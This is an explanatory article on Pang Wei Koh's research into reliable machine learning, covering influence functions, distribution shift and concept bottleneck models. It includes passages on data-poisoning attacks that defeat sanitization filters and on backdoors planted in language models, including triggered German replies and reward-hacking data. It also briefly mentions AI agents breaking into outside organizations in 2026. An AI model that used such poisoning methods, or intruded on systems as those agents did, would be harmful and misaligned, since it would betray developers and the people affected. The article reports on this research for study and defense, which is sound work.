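# Pang Wei Koh's research on reliable machine learning

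## What Koh means by reliable machine learning

Pang Wei Koh is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies why machine learning systems fail and how to make them dependable. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Programs built this way read X-rays, recognize faces and answer questions in ordinary language, but they often work very well on the kind of data their developers had and much worse on other data. Koh and various co-authors have worked on this problem since about 2017, first with classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and later with large language models.

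Koh earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Stanford, where Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller advised him, and then became the third employee of Coursera, the online-course company. He also worked on computational biology, at Stanford and at the biotechnology company Calico Life Sciences. He remained interested in medicine, and according to a 2018 fellowship profile, Facebook Research's *Pang Wei Koh*, he aimed to make models "interpretable and reliable, especially in biomedical applications". He finished his Stanford doctorate in 2022 under Percy Liang, who co-wrote most of his papers from those years, and then became an assistant professor at the University of Washington.

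Recent biographies of Koh all list his position at the University of Washington, but they disagree about his role at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. On his homepage, which survives in an unofficial copy from about the 2025–2026 recruiting season, Koh lists himself as a research scientist at Ai2. *Pang Wei Koh*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds one of his fellowships, calls him a "visiting research scientist" there and adds the title of Singapore AI Visiting Professor. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page used to include both titles, but the latest version lists only his University of Washington position. The omission is weak evidence that either appointment ended, and no source from late 2026 settles the matter. Koh's collaboration with Ai2 is easier to document than his title, since he is a co-author of Olmo 3 (2025), one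 of its openly released language models.

### Training, testing and the second hospital

Imagine a hospital with several thousand chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's verdict: pneumonia or no pneumonia. These are the training data, pairs of an input x (the image) and a label y (the verdict). A model is a formula that turns an image into a predicted verdict, and its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) scores how wrong the model is on one example. Standard training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

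θ̂ = the θ that minimizes (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

A model with enough parameters could memorize the answers, so the developers hold back some X-rays from training, run the finished model on them and calculate the share it gets right, called the test accuracy. If there are enough held-back X-rays and they come from the same source as the ones the model will be used on, test accuracy is a good forecast of the model's accuracy in use. The forecast can be badly wrong under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

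For example, suppose the hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else with a fixed one. The two machines produce slightly different-looking images, and most pneumonia cases come from the portable one. A model can then lower its loss by learning to recognize the portable machine's images. The link between the machine and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the hospital tests the model on 1,000 held-back X-rays. In 950 of them, the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed on the portable machine and those without it on the fixed one, and the model gets 98% right. In the other 50, such as an X-ray of a healthy patient taken in bed, the pairing is reversed, and the model gets 40% right. It therefore gets 931 plus 20 X-rays right, for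 a test accuracy of 95.1%.

A second hospital installs the model. The hospital uses portable machines for everybody, and half of the patients it X-rays have pneumonia, so the link between portable machines and pneumonia holds for only half of them. Even if the model is as accurate within each group as before, its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40%, or 69%, because the mix of patients and machines has changed.

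The 40% is the model's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever predefined group of examples it handles worst. This number is useful because, as long as the accuracies within the groups hold steady, overall accuracy can't fall below it at any hospital, whatever the mix of groups there. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is at that hospital, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. ERM does nothing in particular to raise worst-group accuracy. It counts every X-ray equally, and the awkward cases are 5% of the total, so parameters that do badly on them can still come out best on average.

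The floor has two weaknesses. Somebody has to name the groups in advance, and a developer who never thought about portable machines wouldn't have checked for them. The second hospital might also use a make of scanner that isn't in the training data. Accuracy within the groups may then drop too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Reliability, accuracy, security and alignment

In the abstract of his dissertation, *Reliable machine learning in the wild* (2022), Koh describes unreliability rather than giving a formula for reliability. He writes that deployed systems "can work well in some contexts but fail in others, with severe consequences". His examples illustrate both problems, a changed mix of familiar groups and an unfamiliar setting: facial recognition models that do well on average but fail on particular demographic groups, and medical models that do well in the hospitals they were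 trained on but fail in different ones. In a March 2022 talk at Princeton with the same title, Koh covered the same two cases, subpopulations of the data and new environments.

A reliable system in this sense keeps performing well across the groups of people and the settings it will encounter in use. Koh also requires that developers be able to trace a failure to its cause and correct it. An award profile from the same year, Innovators Under 35's *Pang Wei KOH*, broadens the idea slightly to include noisy data as well as data that have changed.

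This target differs from average accuracy, and a model can do better on one while doing worse on the other. A second X-ray model that ignores the machine might get 92% of the usual cases right and 84% of the awkward ones. Its test accuracy at the first hospital would be 91.6%, below the first model's 95.1%, but at the second hospital it would score 88% against the first model's 69%. A hospital that never changed its machines or its patients, and minded every error equally, would have good reason to prefer the first model. Koh answers in the dissertation that shifts between subpopulations "arise in many important applications", among them medicine and the analysis of satellite images. There is also a moral objection to the first model even if nothing shifts, because it serves patients in the small group badly from the first day.

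Security is also a separate matter, at least in principle. A security researcher assumes an opponent who looks for the weakest point and exploits it. The X-ray model instead faced ordinary variation, because the second hospital had bought different equipment, and Koh's dissertation abstract describes variation of this kind. The distinction is less clear in his wider work, because some of his papers deal with deliberate attacks.

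Alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A model built to maximize a hospital's billing might consistently recommend needless scans for every kind of patient in every hospital. It would be reliable in Koh's sense but badly misaligned. The X-ray model is closer to the reverse case. Everyone agrees on its purpose, but it fails because the training data didn't represent the place where it was used. One could reasonably call its shortcut a small alignment failure, since the doctors wanted it to detect pneumonia and it learned to detect portable X-ray machines. Koh, though, describes such problems in terms of data, groups and environments, and rarely in terms of intentions.

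### The three parts of the dissertation

The dissertation has three parts, on inspecting, training and testing models. For inspection, Koh uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if a training example were given slightly more or less weight. A developer at the second hospital could use them to look for the X-rays from the first hospital that pushed the model towards a wrong diagnosis. For training, he presents group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which directly targets the 40% in the example by minimizing the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. For testing, he presents WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, in fields such as pathology, wildlife conservation and drug discovery.

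Methods that performed best on artificial shifts, which researchers create by altering a dataset, failed when tested on the real shifts in WILDS. Koh concludes that researchers need to develop and evaluate methods in the settings where people will use them.

Koh writes "we" throughout the abstract because he did this research with others. Stanford University's *Publications* list shows that he wrote the 2017 influence-function paper with Liang. Shiori Sagawa and Koh contributed equally to the group DRO paper, with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Liang as co-authors, and Sagawa and Koh are also the lead authors on WILDS, which has 23 authors. In the Princeton talk, Koh also discussed models of the spread of COVID-19 built from anonymized cellphone location data, which he presented as a hard case because the environment kept changing and demographic groups differed so much. Innovators Under 35 credits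 the method behind those models to Koh alone, but his own publication list marks Serina Chang, Emma Pierson and Koh as equal contributors on a paper with seven authors.

The dissertation abstract doesn't mention data poisoning or concept bottleneck models, two well-known lines of Koh's research. Data poisoning means corrupting a model by adding or altering some of its training data. Concept bottleneck models first predict human-specified concepts and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. Timing can't explain the omission, because Jacob Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published on defenses against poisoning in 2017, and the concept bottleneck paper came out in 2020, two years before the dissertation. The abstract therefore doesn't set out a four-part agenda (tracing predictions to data, resisting corrupted data, building models around concepts, coping with shift). That grouping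 is partly a reader's reconstruction, though it may be a good one.

### Public statements on AI safety and governance

Koh has said a good deal about the purpose of his research, but a limited search found very little from him about AI policy or the long-run dangers of AI. He says on his homepage that his group wants to make AI systems "more useful, responsible, and reliable in the real world", and gives faster scientific discovery and universal access to medical advice as examples of possible benefits. The safety label mostly comes from other people. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* discusses the influence-function paper, and Schmidt Sciences lists his fellowship project, on language models that draw on sources they can cite, under "Assurance".

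Koh has co-authored several documents that do deal with governance or risk. The most relevant is *Toward trustworthy AI development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors on mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims about AI. Koh is also one of 116 authors of *On the opportunities and risks of foundation models* (2021), and one of 11 authors of *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), whose first author is Nicholas Carlini. He contributed something to each, but with so many co-authors, we can't infer which recommendations he would defend himself.

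The same caution applies to the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023. It drew 42 delegates over three days, according to *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023) from Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information. Teo greeted Koh as a delegate in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*, and the conference's *Pang Wei KOH* (2023) lists him as a contributor. The delegates drew up 12 questions for the field. In the conference's *List of SCAI Questions* (2023), the first is how to ensure that AI systems are "reliable and trustworthy", which is very close to Koh's subject, and another is about the best governance structures and regulation. But the organizers state in *The SCAI Questions* (2023) that the texts are collective and do not necessarily represent any participant's views.

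Koh's later talks are on topics close to his research. In 2025 he was an invited speaker at workshops on data curation and on language models that handle long texts. LLM Workshop's *Speaker Details* also lists his talk on "reliable and responsible data use".

The search found no statement by Koh on catastrophic risk from AI. In the abstract of the Princeton talk, Koh uses the phrase "catastrophic consequences" for models that fail on a demographic group or in a new environment, not for AI escaping human control. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations in the summer of 2026, UW News asked five University of Washington researchers about the danger in its *Q&A* (2026). Koh was not one of them, but his frequent co-author Noah A. Smith was. Smith argued that the underlying risk depended on the agents' access, permissions and safeguards, and nothing on record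 shows whether Koh agrees.

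## Tracing predictions to training data, and corrupting that data

Suppose the X-ray model wrongly predicts that a healthy patient at the second hospital has pneumonia, and a developer wants to know which training X-rays caused the error. The developer could directly test each training X-ray by deleting it, retraining the model, and running the new model on the patient's image, but this would take several thousand training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to estimate the results of all these runs from one trained model, using influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. This is a kind of data attribution, which means linking a model's output to data, in this case by causal influence.

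### The influence formula

Koh and Liang start by giving one training example z a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimizes R(θ) + ε · ℓ(θ; z), where R(θ) is the average training loss. The new minimum is close to the old one, θ̂, and they calculate how far it has moved.

At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R changes from zero to about HΔ. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, and it records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For the new point to be a minimum, HΔ has to cancel the pull of the extra weight:

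HΔ + ε · ∇ℓ(θ̂; z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

Deleting z takes away the weight of 1/n that it had in the average, so ε = −1/n. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the loss on the test example gives the estimate:

change in test loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(θ̂; z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training-example gradient measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters, and it is small for an X-ray that the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions that barely raise the loss on the other X-rays. The test-loss gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the loss on the patient's image. A positive result means that the loss would rise without z, so z was helping.

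Inverting the Hessian is the most computationally demanding step, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too many to invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix by using Hessian-vector products, a known technique for multiplying H by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. To find s = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z_test), they start with a guess for s, multiply it by H, compare the result with the test-loss gradient, and adjust the guess until the two nearly agree. They compute s once for each test example, then score each training example by taking the dot product of s and that example's gradient.

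The mean of a list of numbers gives a small example of the formula. It is the θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)², so taking a mean is a simple case of standard training. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, an actual change of −1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it divides by five, although only four numbers are left.

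To predict the effect of removing 4 and 10 together, the formula adds their individual influences. The 4 is exactly at the mean, so its gradient is zero and the predicted change is still −1.2, but the actual change is −2. Zero is correct for removing the 4 alone, since the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is also 4. Once the 10 is gone, though, removing the 4 lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2. An example's effect depends on what else is in the training data, and the formula measures it only with all the other examples present.

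### Tests on single examples and on groups

Koh and Liang first checked the formula on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Their estimates closely matched the actual changes when they deleted images of handwritten digits and retrained. They then tried a neural network with 2,616 parameters, which broke the derivation's assumptions because its loss isn't convex and they stopped training before it reached a minimum. They had to add a damping constant to the Hessian to make the calculation work. For the 100 training images with the most influence on one misclassified digit, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

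Another test is closer to the X-ray example. Koh and Liang used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. Influence revealed the problem. For a misclassified child picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples. The model's coefficients didn't reveal it, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. The test was a clear success, but Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, and the model was simple enough for the formula to be accurate.

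Developers often have questions about groups, such as all the X-rays from one hospital, and the mean example suggests that the approximation may be inaccurate for them. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this using logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained without each group. They tried to make the approximation fail, for instance by grouping similar examples. The absolute errors were often large, and the estimates were mostly too small, as with the mean. But the estimates ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical ranking. A developer could therefore use the estimates to learn which source of data matters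 most, but they would give a poor idea of how much it matters.

No theorem guarantees this. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the estimate has the opposite sign from a more exact approximation, the Newton step, and they couldn't fully explain why the estimate does so much better on real data. The Newton step recomputes the Hessian from the remaining examples. It is exact for the mean (−6/4 and −6/3) and was close to the actual effect on most of their datasets, so most of the estimate's error seems to come from using the old Hessian. But the Newton step needs a new inverse for every group. Koh and colleagues also left open whether their findings hold for neural networks.

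### Accuracy in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the comparison with retraining for larger and larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for a network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15.

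Part of the problem was the measurement itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model a little longer without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of the mismatch. First, retraining from scratch starts from fresh parameters and can lead a neural network to a quite different solution, whereas an influence estimate stays near the model's current parameters. Second, damping keeps the estimate even closer to those parameters. Third, the estimate leaves out whatever the model would have gained from further training. The other two parts, the errors from the linear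 approximation and from inexact inversion, were much smaller.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Roughly, it is the change from pushing a trained model to do worse on one example while penalizing any other change to its predictions or parameters. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the formula's estimates had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF.

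This is a good defense of influence functions as a debugging tool, since someone looking for mislabeled X-rays doesn't need to know what a fresh training run would have produced. It is a much weaker defense of using them to decide who deserves credit or blame for a model's behavior. People asking that question usually want to know what would have happened without the data, which the estimates don't reliably predict for deep networks.

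### Attribution in language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than 300 million parameters. Roger Grosse, a co-author of the PBRF paper, and others applied them to models with up to 52 billion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). But in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They attributed this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

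Results were also mixed in *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compared attribution methods at choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, and for some uses simple baselines that don't use attribution did as well or better. The methods got substantially worse at finding toxic examples when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble toxic examples.

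Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on text with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, so they had good reason to think it had learned the pattern from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences near the top. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself" the figure was at most 30%, while BM25, a search formula that just matches words, scored 100%. (BM25 finds matching text, as Ai2's tool OLMoTrace does, and matching text is not evidence of causal influence.)

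Facts were also hard to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top sentences named only one of the two places. But a low score doesn't always mean the method was wrong, because some of the misses may be real influences. A model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee".

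Few users will be able to check an attribution, since validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also raises the concern that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. That would matter a great deal if attributions were ever used to set payments to the owners of training data.

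### Measuring exposure to poisoning

Koh and Liang also used their derivative to estimate how a test prediction would change if someone slightly altered a training image instead of deleting it. They tried this on a classifier that told dogs from fish, which they built by retraining only the last layer of an existing network on 1,800 images. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For 335 of those 591 (57%), they could flip the prediction by altering one training image so slightly that a person wouldn't see the difference. Altering two training images flipped 77% of the predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one.

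Most of these attacks targeted a single test image and used their own altered training set, so the 57% doesn't mean that one bad image ruined the classifier. Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to be harder to attack. They also noted that the attacks might be detectable, because the alterations were tiny in the pixels but large in the network's internal features. A defender can use the same derivative to measure how much a prediction depends on a handful of examples, and therefore how exposed it is to attack.

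### Certified defenses and the failure of sanitization

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) considered an attacker who wants to raise a model's overall error rate. The attacker knows both the clean data and the defender's algorithm, and can add training examples but not change existing ones, much as anybody can open an account and post reviews. The defender uses data sanitization, which means removing anomalous-looking examples before training, in this case those too far from the average of their class.

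Trying out known attacks can't prove such a defense safe, because somebody may think of a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues instead looked for a limit on the damage from every attack of this kind at once. Suppose the poisoned examples amount to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any parameters θ, the total loss, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε · (highest loss on any example the filter lets through)

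Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so this loss can't exceed the smallest value of U(θ). The loss on the clean data alone can't exceed it either, since losses are never negative. If some parameters fit the clean data well and also have low loss on the worst example that could pass the filter, no attack can do much harm. The argument assumes that loss on the training data resembles loss on test data and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. The method for computing the limit also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

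The limits were reassuring on two image tasks. With poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for telling 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. But these figures assume an "oracle" filter that knows the true average of each class. A real defender has to estimate the averages from poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this made the filter much weaker, though the image tasks remained resistant to attack when the poison was 5% or less. Movie-review classification was vulnerable even with the oracle, because text contains so many irrelevant words that an attacker can exploit.

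*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five filters that defenders can build in practice, including filters that discard examples far from their neighbors and examples that the model fits badly. The attacker again knows the clean data and the training procedure, and now also the test data, but can add no more than 3% poisoned data. The existing attacks it tested failed against these filters, but attacks designed with the filters in mind succeeded.

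| Data | Filter | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Oracle | 30% | 1% | at most 7%, certified |
| Digits 1 and 7 (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Movie reviews (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Oracle | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Movie reviews (Koh and colleagues) | Estimated from poisoned data | 3% | 12% | 29% |
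| Spam emails (Koh and colleagues) | Estimated from poisoned data | 3% | 3% | 24% |

The two papers don't contradict each other, because the strongest guarantees apply to a filter that can't be built in practice. The later results also explain why ordinary filters fall short. Anomaly detectors are good at catching independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each looks normal among the others. Poisoned examples needn't have a high loss either. Koh and colleagues add that stronger regularization can make a model easier to attack, even though it limits the effect of any single example. Their main advice is to test every defense against attacks designed to beat it. They left out human inspection, and a person might notice something odd in an example that passes an automatic filter.

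### Poisoning language models

Recent work on corrupting language models' training data is mostly about backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets off behavior that the attacker chose. A backdoor may barely change the average loss, so a limit on average loss would give little protection even if someone extended it to neural networks.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence on whether large amounts of clean data weaken the effect of poisoned data. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data there was. In other studies, clean data did weaken the poison. If Souly's result holds more widely, measuring an attacker's resources as a percentage of the data, as the 2017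 and 2018 papers did, makes attacks on very large training sets look harder than they are.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also strengthen a poisoning attack. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the combined data responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

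Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't separate their effects and tends to associate the German with the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German doesn't appear in the answers. The clean lists include the task without the German, which leaves only the name to associate with it. The X-ray model had similar trouble separating pneumonia from the use of portable machines, but in that case more contrasting examples would have helped.

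The effect also appeared with more worrying behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, each with a prompt that explicitly asked for the cheating. Such prompts are meant to stop the behavior from spreading to situations where nobody asks for it. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were of this kind and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to its original level.

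A developer who audited the poisoned examples by training a model on them alone could therefore find almost nothing wrong. Similarly, the number 4 in the earlier list had no effect on the mean until the 10 was removed. Influence functions don't easily solve this problem, because they estimate the effect of small changes to one training run, and adding 100,000 examples is not a small change.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and an image classifier, with poisoned data they had constructed. They didn't test pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources could first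 remove features that identify the source, such as distinctive templates, but they haven't yet tested this.

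## Human-readable concepts and changing data

Influence functions can identify the training X-rays behind a wrong diagnosis, but not what the model detected in the patient's own image. A radiologist would justify a diagnosis by pointing to features in the image, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models that must base their predictions on such features.

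### Predicting through concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the second, f, turns those scores into the final prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). The training data must therefore include the true value of every concept, as well as the usual inputs and labels.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In sequential training, f learns from g's predicted concepts instead, so it can adjust to g's regular mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

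label loss + λ · concept loss

A large λ keeps the scores close to the true concepts, and a small one lets them drift towards whatever helps predict the label.

One test used 36,369 knee X-rays, ten clinical concepts and a grade of arthritis severity from 0 to 3. The joint and sequential bottleneck models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for a standard model that predicted the grade directly from the X-ray. The knees were a favorable case because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The other test used photographs of 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing color. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, the independent and sequential models about 24%, and the standard model 17.5%.

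The bottleneck also makes concept interventions possible. If the model predicts a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as an artifact, she can correct that value and recompute the grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but no radiologist took part in the experiment, which used values already recorded in the dataset as corrections.

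Correcting a model's concept scores can also make its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on the knee data with λ = 0.01, which gave the label so much priority that the scores no longer matched the concepts well. Replacing those scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had learned from true concepts.

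### Leakage and the cost of concept labels

The harmful corrections are related to a broader problem, concept leakage, in which a concept score carries extra information about the label beyond the concept's true value. Suppose bone spurs are equally present in two knees, but the model gives one a score of 0.91 and the other 0.97. The second part of the model could learn that 0.97 means severe arthritis. A radiologist reading the scores would see two bone spurs and miss the real reason for the different grades. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

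Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy on the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates it by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with many numbers instead of one, scored 0.098. This fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. A third design scored only 0.002 but predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is poor evidence that a model uses its concepts.

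Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalize the concept layer for the information it keeps about the image, and they report less leakage and more dependable interventions. On the bird photographs, the penalty raised the accuracy of seven kinds of bottleneck model by 0.5 to 4.7 percentage points. But without the penalty these models were 64% to 76% accurate, while a black-box model reached 91.9%, a much larger gap than in the 2020 paper.

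*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people rarely list every concept that matters. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model that also had 500 unlabeled values identified 73.3%. Models of this kind often ignore corrections, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalizes mistakes the model makes even when every concept has its true value. With this loss, corrections worked well, and the model's five largest weights for each species were nearly the same as the independent bottleneck's.

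This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. It is less convincing as a defense of the explanations, since most of the extra accuracy presumably comes from information that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and is less accurate. He accepts that leakage may make interventions much less effective under distribution shift and may help a model learn shortcuts, but he sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, which is a large omission for a hospital about to install the model somewhere new.

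The other main objection is the cost of labeling the concepts. Koh and colleagues answered that good concepts can reduce the number of examples needed. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it. A doctor who is already looking at an X-ray may be able to add concept labels cheaply. Newer methods generate concepts automatically, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that they still tend to be less accurate than black-box models and need concepts that people can put into words and existing models can recognize.

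Checking concepts also takes time once a model is in use. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues reduced this work by asking a person only about concepts that were uncertain, likely to change the prediction and easy to check. With five questions per image, accuracy was 5–10% higher than with competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

### Explanations added after training

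A developer could avoid the labeling by training a standard network and explaining its predictions afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried to recover the knee concepts from a standard network's internal values, but the error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even if they had recovered the concepts accurately, they still wouldn't have known how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

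Feature attribution, a more common kind of after-the-fact explanation, gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Koh co-wrote and *PNAS* published in 2024, proved a limit on methods that are "complete" and "linear". Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's term. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

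Suppose a loan model's only input is income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. Completeness alone then requires the score for income to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. If model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1, income gets a score of 1 in both. But a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, and the applicant can't work out from the score whether a raise would help.

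Bilodeau and colleagues proved that model classes as flexible as typical neural networks always contain pairs like this. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. This worst-case result doesn't show that the methods fail on the networks people actually train, but in experiments on real datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images.

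The theorem doesn't cover every explanation made after training. The gradient, for instance, correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of feature importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model many times with the feature changed. A concept intervention is a similar test for concepts, since it changes the score for a bone spur and recomputes the grade.

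### Birds on the wrong background

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model when the data change. They made a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test data, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the robins might all appear on grass. The joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for the standard model.

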